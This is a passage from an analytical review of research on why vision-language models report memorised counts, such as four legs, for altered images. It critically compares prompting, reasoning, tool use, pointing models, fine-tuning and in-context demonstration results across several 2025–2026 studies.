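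Wang and Li then examined the models' attention to find the cause of the remaining gap. In the middle layers, each demonstration's label attended to the correct object in its own picture, even when the model later answered wrongly. But the position from which the model answers paid almost no attention to the labels or those objects until later layers, when the labels' attention had become less focused on the objects. They conclude that the models work out the rule from the examples but don't reliably apply it to the new picture.

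Their attempt to fix this only weakly supports the explanation. They copied the attention pattern from the layer with the sharpest focus into later layers, and accuracy on a similar odd-one-out test rose by at most 1.1 points. The link between label and object may account for little of the gap, or the fix may be too crude. Either way, the models had no remembered answer for the shapes, so image demonstrations can work less well than text even without a prior to overcome. A model could likewise connect "5-legged" with the elk's legs and then fail to count the cat's.

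### Whether the models ignore context

A model that still answers "four" after a correctly labelled exception seems to be ignoring its context. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The prompt contained true labels, one of which showed that an animal in this set had five legs.
2. A model that used those labels would answer "five" for a new animal with five visible legs.
3. The model answered "four".
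4. Therefore, the model did not use the labels.

The labels were true, but a model that misread the elk or mixed up the labels, as o4-mini may have done, would have concluded that the prompt contained an error rather than an exception.

The claim that a model using the labels would answer "five" is the weakest part, because it holds only when the new image is strong evidence. If the model's vision is so poor that the image favours five over four by only 2 to 1, "four" can remain the better answer. Even if the model treats the label as certainly correct and raises its estimate of exceptions to 1 in 10, the chance of five legs is only 18 per cent. The context has then changed the model's estimate almost a thousandfold without changing its answer.

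The demonstrations changed the answers of both o4-mini and GPT-4.1, so it is also too simple to say that the model just answered "four". When a model's response mentions a label and disputes it, the model has processed the label and rejected it, which calls for a different remedy than if it had ignored the label.

A more direct test is to change the labels and see how the answers change. Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels on 32 demonstrations, using simple drawings with no canonical answer. The largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 81.1 per cent without demonstrations and 57.5 per cent with the shuffled ones, so it was clearly relying on which label went with which picture. The smallest, with 2 billion, went from 63.7 to 63.4 per cent, so it may be fair to say that it ignores context, at least on this task.

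An experimenter could vary how many of the animal demonstrations show an extra leg, a comparison that Vo and colleagues don't report. If the model answered "five" more often as more demonstrations showed an extra leg, it would be using the demonstrations, whatever it wrote about their labels.

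## Instructions, reasoning, tools and training to count

Showing a model a labelled picture of a five-legged elk is an indirect way to get it to count the legs on a cat. Researchers have also asked models to look at the picture, let them reason for longer, given them tools, and trained them to count. Some of these methods barely work and others work well, and the differences help to explain why models give the canonical answer.

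### Asking the model to look

The first of three requests that Vo and colleagues tried was placed before each question. It began "Do not assume from prior knowledge" and told the model to rely on what was visible. Across the seven subject areas of VLMBias, it raised the mean accuracy of the five main models by 1.87 points. The second request asked the model to double-check its answer, which added 2.70 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most, 4.27 points, and o4-mini the least, 0.36. Asking for a check also hints that the answer is wrong, so even this small gain may not come from re-examining the picture.

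The third request, used only for the animals, told the model to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then state the number. Accuracy rose by 0.67 points, to 2.80 per cent, and the bias rate fell from 94.14 to 93.05 per cent. Claude gained five correct answers out of 273. The procedure would work if a model followed it, but a model can list two front legs and two back legs from memory as easily as it can write "four".

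Alzahrani and colleagues seem to have had more success on CounterCount. Their warning about altered images raised accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered the bias rate by 4.8. (People scored 97.5 per cent without the warning and 97.8 per cent with it.) But the CounterCount models started with about half of their answers correct, so a small effect could change many more of them. One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of a correct answer, the share correct divided by the share wrong, before and after each change.

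| Change | Test pictures | Accuracy before, after (%) | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not assume from prior knowledge" | VLMBias, all areas | 17.05, 18.92 | 1.14 |
| Double-check the answer | VLMBias, all areas | 17.05, 19.75 | 1.20 |
| Locate, then count | VLMBias, animals | 2.12, 2.80 | 1.33 |
| Warning about altered images | CounterCount | 49.5, 53.8 | 1.19 |
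| Blur everything but the counted parts | CounterCount | 49.5, 53.8 | 1.19 |
| Remove the background | VLMBias, all areas | 17.05, 38.14 | 3.00 |

By this measure, the warning had about as little effect as the requests in VLMBias. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different models and subjects, and the figure for locating and counting is based on only a few answers. Still, most of the apparent difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from differences in the models' baselines.

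Unlike "do not assume", the warning gave the models new information about how common odd counts were in the set, which should have been an advantage. There is little sign that this helped, whereas the blunter hint that GPT-4.1 received alongside labelled examples did seem to help.

Removing the background was the only change that had a large effect. CounterCount used heavy blurring, with a radius of 48 pixels on images 480 pixels wide, but left the telltale parts sharp.

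Alzahrani and colleagues also increased the models' attention to the counted parts directly, rather than through the prompt. They chose the 5 to 10 per cent of attention heads (the units that each compute their own attention weights) that already favoured those parts most. In these heads, they doubled or tripled the weight on the parts before the weights were rescaled to add up to one. In some versions, they also blocked attention to the rest of the image. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, with gains from 0.9 to 5.8 points.

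Those gains are a best case, because the researchers tried 12 settings, kept the best one for each model, and used boxes that people had drawn around the right parts. If attention to the wrong part of the image were the main cause of the errors, the change should have fixed more of them, although it affected only a small share of the attention heads.

### Making a familiar picture unfamiliar

In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) got better results by disguising the task. He tested 14 models on the animals, logos, flags and game boards from VLMBias, turning the pictures upside down, rewording the questions, or doing both. The reworded animal question asked the model to count the visible legs but report them as "ITEMs".

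Turning the pictures over raised accuracy across the four areas from 11.6 to 13.3 per cent, and rewording alone raised it to 15.0 per cent. Doing both raised it to 20.7 per cent, a larger gain than the sum of the separate gains. All 14 models improved. On the animals, the combination raised accuracy from 3.6 to 22.2 per cent and lowered the bias rate from 93.2 to 67.5 per cent.

Turning the puma upside down does not change its five legs or make them easier to see, so the improvement supports the view that a familiar picture and a familiar question together trigger the remembered number. The rewording also specified visible legs, so the question could no longer be read as being about the species. This clarification probably explains little of the gain, because the models in VLMBias improved little when told to answer from what was visible. The method is not a general solution, since accuracy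 on logos rose only from 13.9 to 15.7 per cent.

Alam also tested whether models struggle to override a familiar meaning when the picture contains nothing odd. He showed them finished games, such as noughts and crosses, and asked who had won or lost. The prompt stated either the usual rule or a reversed one, under which three in a row loses. On the same boards, mean accuracy was 67.1 per cent with the usual rule and 52.5 per cent with the reversed one, little better than guessing between two players.

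Replacing "winner" and "loser" with the nonsense words "KAP" and "POM" raised accuracy under the reversed rule to 63.1 per cent. When the prompt explained that KAP meant a favourable outcome, accuracy fell back to 53.5 per cent. The gap also appeared when the models received the board as text instead of an image. An instruction that contradicts a strong association is evidently hard for these models to apply, even without an image. This may partly explain why asking them to ignore prior knowledge helps so little.

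### Answering from the image or from memory on request

The instructions described so far all direct a model to rely on the image. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models could answer from either the image or prior knowledge when told which to use. Its benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 examples about colour, size, weight, count and a mixed category called "spatial-temporal", which includes questions such as what surrounds the Eiffel Tower. The 390 counting examples come from VLMBias and two other benchmarks.

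The model gets each question twice, once with a prompt to consider only the image and once with a prompt to ignore it. For a horse with five legs, the correct answers are five and then four, and the model scores only if it gets both right. In the main results, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to "five" and "four" instead of requiring it to write the answers. "Five" had to be more probable under the first instruction and "four" under the second. A model that ignores the instruction and gives the same answer both times therefore scores zero, and one that picks at random each time scores 25 per cent.

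Before running this test, they checked whether the altered detail survives inside the models. Using only ordinary photographs, they trained a decoder to redraw pictures from the image tokens in a model's last layer. Then they gave it the tokens for the altered animals in VLMBias. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4 to 97.8 per cent of them, depending on the model. The three models themselves scored close to zero on the same animals.

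The decoder had never seen an altered animal in training, so the extra leg almost certainly came from the tokens. This avoids one weakness of the linear probes in VLMBias, which could have learned to detect traces of editing. But like a probe, the decoder can't show that the information reaches the position from which the model answers.

The main test covered six open models, each with fewer than ten billion parameters. In a second version, the researchers replaced the picture with a sentence stating the same unusual fact.

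| Condition | Both answers right, image (%) | Both answers right, text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 14.7 | 43.4 |
| Instruction, after fine-tuning | 52.7 | 86.3 |
| Steering, with no instruction | 37.7 | 53.3 |

The untrained models scored below chance with images, which means they tended to rely on one source whatever the prompt said. For counts, weights and the spatial-temporal questions, that source was usually memory. For colour and size it was usually the image, which fits the earlier result with blue strawberries.

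The models did worse with pictures than with text mainly because they followed pictures less often. They were about equally good at ignoring a picture (68.9 per cent) and ignoring a sentence (69.5 per cent), but they followed a sentence 73.9 per cent of the time and a picture only 45.7 per cent. On counting questions, they got both answers right for 2.8 per cent of the pictures and 60.4 per cent of the sentences.

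The remembered number is therefore not especially hard to displace, since these models usually abandoned it when a sentence stated a different one. Li and colleagues treat the text scores as an upper limit because the sentence gave the models the count. Their conclusion that models see the evidence but fail to use it is reasonable if "use" includes counting, such as getting the number five from five visible legs.

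The fine-tuning results support this. Li and colleagues trained the models only on 1,136 spatial-temporal examples. Scores on colour, which the models had not trained on, rose to nearly 80 per cent, so the training taught a general ability to switch between image and memory. Counting scores rose from almost nothing but stayed well below those for colour, which shows that a model can learn to follow the picture without learning to count what is in it.

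Steering achieved part of this control with no instruction. The researchers found a single direction u in the activations that separates answering from the image and answering from memory. At one layer, they replaced the activations h with

h − (u·h)u + cu,

which removes whatever h has along u and puts a constant c in its place. One value of c favours the image and another favours memory. They learned the direction from the fine-tuned models and applied it to the originals, where it raised the score from 14.7 to 37.7 per cent. A random direction lowered it to 5.9 per cent. The balance between image and memory is therefore something an outsider can adjust inside the original models, even though instructions adjust it poorly.

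### Longer reasoning

WhatIfVis required an immediate answer, but models might count better if they could write down intermediate steps. In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues switched on reasoning in four open models, with up to 16,384 tokens per response. The gains were modest, with accuracy on the altered images rising by 3.8 points and the bias rate falling by 3.2 points.

Vo and colleagues grouped the answers of Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini by the number of reasoning tokens used. Accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the number of tokens increased, then declined with further increases. They attribute the decline to overthinking.

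That may be right, but the models set their own reasoning length, and the questions differed. A chessboard with a missing piece probably takes more reasoning than a puma, and o3 and o4-mini were far more accurate on chess than on animals, so the rise could come partly from the mix of subjects. The models may also have reasoned longest on questions they were already failing. To test the explanation, researchers would need to set different reasoning limits for the same question.

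The bias rate kept falling as reasoning grew longer, even where accuracy also fell, so the longest reasoning must have produced more wrong answers of other kinds. o4-mini showed the same pattern after the hint and after the backgrounds were removed. It gave the usual number less often without becoming more accurate.

On 36.1 per cent of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens. Vo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in what the model remembers. A question about an animal's legs looks trivial, so a model that reasons at length only when a question looks hard will reason little about it, even if the picture makes it difficult.

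### Tools that the model seldom used

Zooming in on the legs ought to help if the problem is fine detail. To test this, Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini in the ChatGPT interface, where it could write Python code to crop and enlarge the picture. Because the interface limited how many questions they could send, they used only the largest version of each picture, both with and without tools. Accuracy was 23.18 per cent without tools and 25.08 per cent with them, and the bias rate fell from 71.03 to 68.92 per cent. (Their appendix also gives a gain of 4.83 points, but that compares the largest pictures with the average over all three sizes.)

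One reason for the small gain is that o4-mini used the tools on only 29.66 per cent of questions. When it did, its accuracy averaged 51.59 per cent, which Vo and colleagues take as evidence that tools are highly effective. But o4-mini selected those questions itself, and it might have done as well on them without tools.

The chess and xiangqi results show how misleading this selection can be. When o4-mini used tools, it answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. But its accuracy over all the questions was 51.04 per cent with tools available and 53.12 per cent without them. If the tools had been the main reason for the 75 per cent accuracy, making them available should have raised the overall figure.

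On animals, o4-mini used tools for 72 of the 182 questions (39.56 per cent), more often than average, but answered only six of those 72 correctly (8.33 per cent). It got no other animal questions right, so tools may have helped a little. In 57 of the 72 cases it still gave the usual number of legs after running code on the picture, so it is hard to blame the failure on small or blurry legs.

### Models that point before they count

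The best results on the animals came from much smaller models that count differently. Moondream-2B, Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B are open models trained to point, which means giving the coordinates of each object they find. Vo and colleagues used Moondream's counting function, which returns a list of points, and counted the points to get the answer. They did not control when the two Molmo models pointed.

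| Model | Animals, all answers: correct (%) | Animals, when pointing: correct (%) | All seven areas: correct (%) | All seven areas: bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream-2B | 74.36 | 74.36 | 33.27 | 46.78 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 45.79 | 82.78 | 38.39 | 32.80 |
| Molmo-72B | 48.90 | 90.11 | 36.39 | 23.92 |

The five main commercial models averaged 2.12 per cent on these animals. Moondream has about two billion parameters, so neither size nor general ability explains its lead.

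The scores for the Molmo models when pointing have the same problem as the scores for tools, because the models chose which questions to point on. The wording of the questions gives a better comparison, because the researchers chose it. On the same pictures, the two models pointed for 38.87 per cent of the questions that began "How many" and 63.18 per cent of those that began "Count". Accuracy rose from 29.49 to 45.29 per cent, or about two more correct answers for every three more uses of pointing. The same change of wording raised the accuracy of the five commercial models, which did not point, by only 1.20 points, so most of the Molmo models' gain probably came from the pointing itself.

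Pointing may work because it leaves memory less opportunity to supply the number. A model can write "4" by recognising the puma from its face and recalling how many legs pumas usually have. Moondream has to produce a separate location for each leg, and ordinary software then counts the locations, so the language model never has to choose between "4" and "5". The memorised count could still make it stop after four points. The commercial models were also asked to locate each leg before counting, but they could answer without doing so.

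Counting by pointing has limits. Moondream scored 1.79 per cent on the game boards, where it had to count rows, columns or lines, and zero on the patterned grids, where it had to count the marks in one cell. On chess and xiangqi, Molmo-7B-D was less accurate when it pointed (7.83 per cent) than overall (24.31 per cent). The earlier check on ordinary pictures covered only the five commercial models, so it isn't clear how often a pointing model would count five legs on a normal puma.

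### Larger models

Vo and colleagues suggested, based on two pairs of open models, that larger models are more biased because they have memorised more facts. The table adds the share of answers that were neither correct nor canonical, which somewhat changes the interpretation of these results.

| Model | Correct (%) | Canonical or expected answer (%) | Other wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12.15 | 58.96 | 28.89 |
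| Pixtral Large (124 billion parameters) | 13.60 | 72.31 | 14.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.62 | 52.56 | 30.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.87 | 67.94 | 18.19 |

The larger models gave the canonical answer more often, but mainly in place of other wrong answers. The larger Pixtral was even slightly more accurate than the smaller one. This looks more like a model recognising the subject reliably and making fewer stray errors than like knowledge overriding counts that a smaller model gets right. On the animals, none of the four models scored above 0.18 per cent, so there were almost no correct counts to override.

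Model size also had no consistent effect on bias. Among the pointing models, Molmo-72B had a lower bias rate than Molmo-7B-D, and in CounterCount, bias fell as size increased in most open model families. How a model has learned to use images seems to affect bias more than how much it can remember.

### Training on counts

Several groups tried to improve counting through training in 2026, mostly on ordinary pictures. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that training on synthetic counting images raised accuracy on CountBenchQA, a test with real photographs, from 42.16 to 47.86 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 87.98 to 90.22 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) describes a similar improvement in LLaVA-1.5-13B after training on extra questions with answers from 2 to 10. Neither result is much evidence of how well these models would count the legs of a five-legged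 animal, because models that count ordinary objects well can still fail on altered ones.

Alam trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to count the legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, then tested them on the VLMBias pictures of altered animals. He used two training methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones.

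| Model | Altered animals, before training (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 | 34.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

The drawings look nothing like photographs of pumas, so the models must have learned something about counting legs that carried over. Alam also tested them on unaltered animals, where accuracy had been near the maximum and changed little. This rules out the possibility that the models had learned to add one to the usual number, which the few-shot results for GPT-4.1 could not rule out. But the best of the trained models was still wrong on about two in three altered animals, and gains on the other subjects were small and inconsistent.

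Such training may work mainly by changing how a model uses the visual information its encoder already provides. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) examines this in Qwen3-VL-4B during reinforcement learning on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. Accuracy on visual questions rose from 42.22 to 51.89 per cent. A probe on the vision encoder scored about 72 per cent throughout, while one in the middle of the language model improved from 78.89 to 85.00 per cent. The task involved no canonical counts, but the result fits the evidence that the encoder's output already contains information about the extra leg.

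Training can also replace one fixed habit with another. When Alam trained the Qwen models on board games with only the usual rules, the models got better at those rules and worse at the reversed ones. Training on only the reversed rules had the opposite effect. Models trained on both sets of rules for two games improved on both sets for two other games.

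## When more numerous and balanced examples help

People who use a model through a company's service usually can't retrain it, but they can choose what goes in the prompt. Wang and colleagues at Princeton University showed in October 2026 that well-chosen demonstrations can correct many answers without training. With sixteen demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B became 27.2 points more accurate on counterfactual images and 2.9 points more accurate on original ones, averaged over five visual tasks. Counting animals' legs was the hardest of the five, and some models barely improved at it.

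### Choosing the demonstrations

The other four tasks were naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. In each, the familiar answer can conflict with the picture. One stop sign, for example, is a diamond instead of an octagon. Google's Gemini edited the counterfactual images and also redrew the originals, so that a model couldn't easily tell them apart by Gemini's visual style. Two annotators then answered the question for every picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept a picture only if both annotators gave the intended answer and found it clear. For leg counting, 110 of 302 edited pictures passed.

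Each prompt contained 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations from the same task as the question. The researchers balanced the labels so that a model couldn't raise its score by repeating the most common one. For example, a prompt with sixteen animals had three for each leg count from one to five, plus one extra animal. They also mixed original and counterfactual images as evenly as the labels allowed. For each task and prompt length, they drew ten sets of demonstrations, tested every question with each set and averaged the results.

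Accuracy depended heavily on the set of demonstrations. With sixteen demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 53.7 per cent accuracy at leg counting, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points between sets. An experiment with a single set could easily have found a huge gain or very little.

Two control settings used computer-drawn shapes. In the "simple" setting, the model counted one to eight circles, which have no usual number to remember. In the "no-prior" setting, the question mentioned only "target shapes", so the model had to work out from the demonstrations that the circles were the target. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 43.8 to 71.9 per cent in the no-prior setting. This gain shows that the model can infer a task from examples, but it is not evidence about memory, because the question was unclear without demonstrations.

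### How demonstrations could change the answer

Wang and colleagues write their mixture equation in full, with the demonstrations included, as

P(answer | image, question, demonstrations) = Σₛ P(answer | image, question, s) × P(s | image, question, demonstrations).

Here s is a procedure, such as recalling or counting, and the sum runs over all such procedures. The demonstrations appear only in the last factor, so they can make the model more likely to count but can't make it count better.

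The invented model from earlier counts correctly nine times out of ten but gives counting only 10 per cent of the weight. Suppose demonstrations raise this weight to 70 per cent. Recall is always right on original images and always wrong on counterfactual ones.

| Image | Accuracy with 10% weight on counting (%) | Accuracy with 70% weight on counting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.1 × 90 = 9 | 0.7 × 90 = 63 |
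| Original | 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 100 = 99 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 100 = 93 |

The model gains 54 points on counterfactual images. It loses 6 on originals because it now sometimes miscounts legs when it would have recalled the right number from memory. If demonstrations taught only the answer format, scores on both kinds of image should improve about equally.

### Results for counting legs

The results for the two larger Qwen3-VL models follow this pattern. The table shows how leg-counting accuracy changes between zero and sixteen demonstrations.

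| Qwen3-VL size (parameters) | Counterfactual images (points) | Original images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | +11.0 | −5.7 |
| 8 billion | +8.6 | 0.0 |
| 32 billion | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| 235 billion | +29.4 | −6.3 |

If the models use only these two procedures, the gain on counterfactual images equals the added weight on counting times the accuracy of counting, and the loss on original images equals the same added weight times the error rate of counting. The results for both larger models fit a counting accuracy of about 82 per cent. That is plausible, though the calculation assumes that the models count equally well on both kinds of image.

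With sixteen demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on the counterfactual animals rose from 4.2 to 35.8 per cent, but it still got nearly two in three wrong. Gemma-4 31B did much better, rising from 21.3 to 70.1 per cent. When the researchers added more counterfactual animals to the test, Qwen3-VL 32B's overall accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 23.5 to 48.3 per cent.

The loss on originals is less certain than the gain, because the paper's figures conflict. It lists 110 of the 200 leg pictures, or 55 per cent, as counterfactual. But the overall gain of 20.7 points for Qwen3-VL 32B fits the changes in the table only if about 70 per cent were counterfactual. Seven of ten models also scored exactly 30.0 per cent without demonstrations, the score they would get by always giving the usual number if 30 per cent of the pictures were originals. If the listed 55 per cent is correct, Qwen3-VL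 32B's overall and counterfactual scores imply that its accuracy on originals rose by about seven points.

Wang and colleagues report that demonstrations also helped four other model families. At around 30 billion parameters, these gained 11.5 to 30.3 points overall, compared with 9.7 for Qwen3-VL. The third column below gives the average gain calculated from the paper's results for the five tasks, weighted by the number of pictures in each.

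| Model | Published overall gain (points) | Gain implied by the separate tasks (points) | Circles: none, sixteen demonstrations (%) | Legs: none, sixteen demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 9.7 | 10.0 | 93.8, 95.5 | 33.0, 53.7 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 11.5 | 11.1 | 54.4, 83.8 | 42.0, 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 15.5 | 2.3 | 84.4, 82.9 | 30.0, 31.0 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 18.3 | 3.2 | 63.8, 89.1 | 30.0, 30.6 |
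| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.3 | 19.6 | 95.6, 94.6 | 30.0, 46.6 |

The two gains match for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 but not for the other three. InternVL3.5 gained at most 6.2 points on any single task, so its average gain can't be 18.3. The claim that all five families improved still holds, but two of the improvements look small.

Those two models' scores on leg counting hardly changed. Sixteen demonstrations made InternVL3.5 much better at counting circles, but its score on animals stayed close to what it would get by always giving each animal's usual number of legs. Balanced demonstrations therefore don't reliably overcome a memorised count, even in a model that can use them to count something else.

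Gemma-4 31B's gain on animals is harder to interpret because its accuracy on circles rose nearly as much, by 29.4 points. The demonstrations may therefore have helped partly by clarifying the task or the answer format. Qwen3-VL 32B already counted circles well, so a better understanding of the format can't explain much of its gain on animals.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Longer prompts alone did not help Qwen3-VL 32B, since blank pictures of the same size lowered its accuracy. In another control, Wang and colleagues removed the question text from both the demonstrations and the test item, leaving only pictures and answers. Leg-counting accuracy was 38.9 per cent, compared with 32.1 without demonstrations and 54.4 with the full ones. The model gained a little from pictures and answers alone, but most of the benefit required the question text.

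The researchers also checked whether the model was using the legs in the new picture. They identified the parts of the model's image representation that seemed to carry information about legs, then hid those parts while it answered. With sixteen demonstrations in the prompt, this reduced accuracy from 54.4 to 24.3 per cent. The improvement disappeared without the visual evidence, so the demonstrations had evidently taught the model more than to pick an unusual number at random.

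Demonstrations helped about as much when the prompt stated the usual number. The researchers inserted a true sentence about the species, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", before the test question but not in the demonstrations. This lowered accuracy without demonstrations from 33.0 to 28.9 per cent. Sixteen demonstrations raised it to 51.0 per cent, a gain of 22.1 points, compared with 20.7 without the sentence. So the demonstrations could overcome a reminder in the text as well as any association prompted by the animal's appearance.

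Without demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma-4 31B gave many correct counts on counterfactual animals a probability close to zero, so "five" was often not a close second to "four". Sixteen demonstrations raised these probabilities substantially and left those on original animals mostly unchanged. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come from tiny shifts between two almost equally likely answers.

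### Attention and masking

To see what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues compared how much attention two kinds of image token received as the models answered. They sorted the tokens using logit lens and LatentLens, which match a token's activations to the words they most resemble. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, a token that matched "peacock" was a prior cue, because it supports the remembered answer of two, while one that matched "leg" was a grounding cue.

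The next table compares these changes with the gains in leg counting. The attention figures are in thousandths per token and come from tests of both leg counting and colour naming. For scale, if Qwen3-VL spread its attention evenly over a picture, each token would get 3.9 thousandths.

| Model | Change in attention to prior cues | Change in attention to grounding cues | Change in leg-counting accuracy (points) |
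|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | −3.41 | +0.59 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | −2.91 | +1.21 | +20.7 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | −2.62 | +0.71 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-4 31B | −2.02 | +1.23 | +34.4 |

All four models shifted attention from the animal's identity to its legs. In each family, the smaller model's attention to the identity fell more sharply, but its accuracy improved far less, so attending less to "peacock" is not enough to produce a correct count. The increase in attention to the legs matches the accuracy gains better, though four models are too few to establish a relationship.

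Masking gives stronger evidence because it changes the model's behaviour directly. The researchers gave no demonstrations and blocked the answer from using the prior-cue tokens. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen tokens that were neither kind of cue.

| Model | No change (%) | Random tokens blocked (%) | Prior cues blocked (%) | Sixteen demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
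| Qwen3-VL 32B | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 40.9 | 36.5 | 58.8 | 73.9 |

In this experiment the models always gave their most probable answer, so the scores differ slightly from those above. Blocking the tokens that identify the animal raised scores by more than half as much as sixteen demonstrations did. Blocking random tokens lowered scores, so the benefit came from what the identifying tokens represented. The result agrees with the earlier experiments that removed backgrounds or turned pictures upside down, but blocking tokens leaves the picture intact, so damage to the legs can't have affected the result.

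Masking may understate the role of the animal's identity. The researchers blocked the tokens only while the model generated its answer. By then, information about the animal could already have passed from those tokens to the words of the question. Demonstrations may also make it clear that the question is about this animal and not its species, which masking can't do.

### Where more demonstrations stop helping

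If demonstrations only change which procedure a model uses, they should help less when its counting is poor. Wang and colleagues found this with the counterfactual animals, such as four-legged birds, where demonstrations helped less at higher leg counts, especially four and five. They then tested 450 pictures, each showing 8 to 16 plain shapes. Demonstrations improved accuracy for some numbers of shapes but not others, and lowered it for 10 and 15.

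Some small models got worse at tasks they could already do. After 16 demonstrations, accuracy at counting circles fell from 95.0 to 23.3 per cent for Qwen3.5 4B and from 87.5 to 26.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The researchers suggest that prompts with 16 or 32 pictures may be too long, at over 100,000 tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the 256 tokens per picture that they report for Qwen3-VL. At that rate, 32 pictures would take about 8,000 tokens.

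Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, found similar losses on an easier task, sorting small photographs into four familiar classes. Qwen2-VL-2B was right 94 per cent of the time with no examples, 43 per cent with one and 38 per cent with 64, although every label was correct. Most of the drop came with the first example, so the length of the prompt can't be the main cause. With one example, 83 per cent of the model's answers repeated that example's label.

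Larger commercial models can fail this way too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88 to 12 per cent with four demonstrations before partly recovering, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Amazon models stayed accurate. The Sonnet result comes from a single run with a few dozen questions, so the exact figures may not hold. When Rostami replaced the class names with arbitrary words, Sonnet learned these from the demonstrations. So a model that can learn a new rule from examples can still get worse at something it already knew.

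Copying a recent label explains Qwen2-VL-2B's collapse better than Rostami's suggestion that the collapse appears when demonstrations have to override a strong prior. That suggestion can't be quite right for the photographs, because their labels were the ordinary names and agreed with the model's prior. Balancing the labels wouldn't prevent the copying, since some label always comes last.

### Whether two demonstrations were too few

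In the 2025 experiment by Vo and colleagues, prompts with two labelled animals raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 9.52 to 25.27 per cent but barely helped o4-mini. Wang and colleagues call this a null result and blame the use of too few demonstrations with too little variety in their labels. "Null" is wrong for GPT-4.1, but the small effect of the same prompts on o4-mini still needs explaining.

The number of demonstrations probably matters. The larger Qwen3-VL models kept improving from 16 to 32, and there is a good theoretical reason to expect a delay before the first visible gain. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which is about text models, describes a model's belief in a concept after seeing examples as

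log odds after the examples = log odds before + evidence from the examples.

The evidence grows with the number of examples, though less than proportionally. To illustrate with invented numbers and ignoring that slowdown, if each demonstration doubled the odds that a model would count instead of recalling, a model that started at odds of 1 to 9 would have a 31 per cent chance of counting after two demonstrations, and one that started at 1 to 1,000 would have a 0.4 per cent chance. After sixteen, both would count more than 98 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini could differ in their starting odds in this way, since o4-mini began with almost no correct answers.

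Rostami observed such a delay when the class names were arbitrary words. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 32 per cent with no demonstrations, 31 per cent with two, 57 per cent with four and 80 per cent with sixteen. But a model can't guess an arbitrary name before it has been shown, and two demonstrations can show at most two of the four names. Counting doesn't have this limit, because a model can already answer "five" without a demonstration.

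That difference weakens the argument about label variety. A model that had seen only "4-legged" and "5-legged" might be less likely to answer "three" for a bird. But 408 of the 546 questions in the 2025 test were about five-legged mammals, for which "5-legged" was the right label. With plain labels, o4-mini got ten questions right in total, so most of its errors were on the mammals, and missing labels can't explain those errors.

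The 2026 results also don't separate the effects of the number and variety of demonstrations, which increase together because a prompt needs at least five animals to show all five leg counts. Testing sixteen demonstrations with only the labels "four" and "five", or five with every label, would help show which matters. The pictures and models changed between the two studies as well, so a larger gain in 2026 may not come from the demonstrations at all.

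The models that didn't improve are a more serious problem for the explanation. InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored almost the same with sixteen label-balanced demonstrations as with none. If o4-mini resembled them, a longer prompt would have made little difference. Wang and colleagues didn't test o4-mini or any other OpenAI model, and they switched reasoning off in their main runs. In their separate test on other models, reasoning did no consistent harm.

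Their finding about weak skills explains o4-mini's results better than their objection to the 2025 prompts does. After the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number but still didn't find the right one. Five-legged animals, which made up three quarters of the 2025 test, were also among the cases where demonstrations helped least in 2026.

So the two studies conflict less than the phrase "null result" suggests. Demonstrations can weaken a remembered count, and this raises accuracy in models that can count what they see, such as Gemma-4 31B and, to some extent, GPT-4.1. It is still unknown whether sixteen demonstrations would raise o4-mini's accuracy, but anyone who still has access to the model could easily test this.

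### Whether the models learned to expect exceptions

A model that improves with mixed demonstrations may have learned to count, or it may have learned that unusual leg counts are common in this set and become more likely to report one. The balanced labels make the second explanation hard to rule out. Birds normally have two legs and mammals four, so every animal labelled one, three or five is an exception. A prompt with three animals for each label therefore has at least nine exceptions among its sixteen animals.

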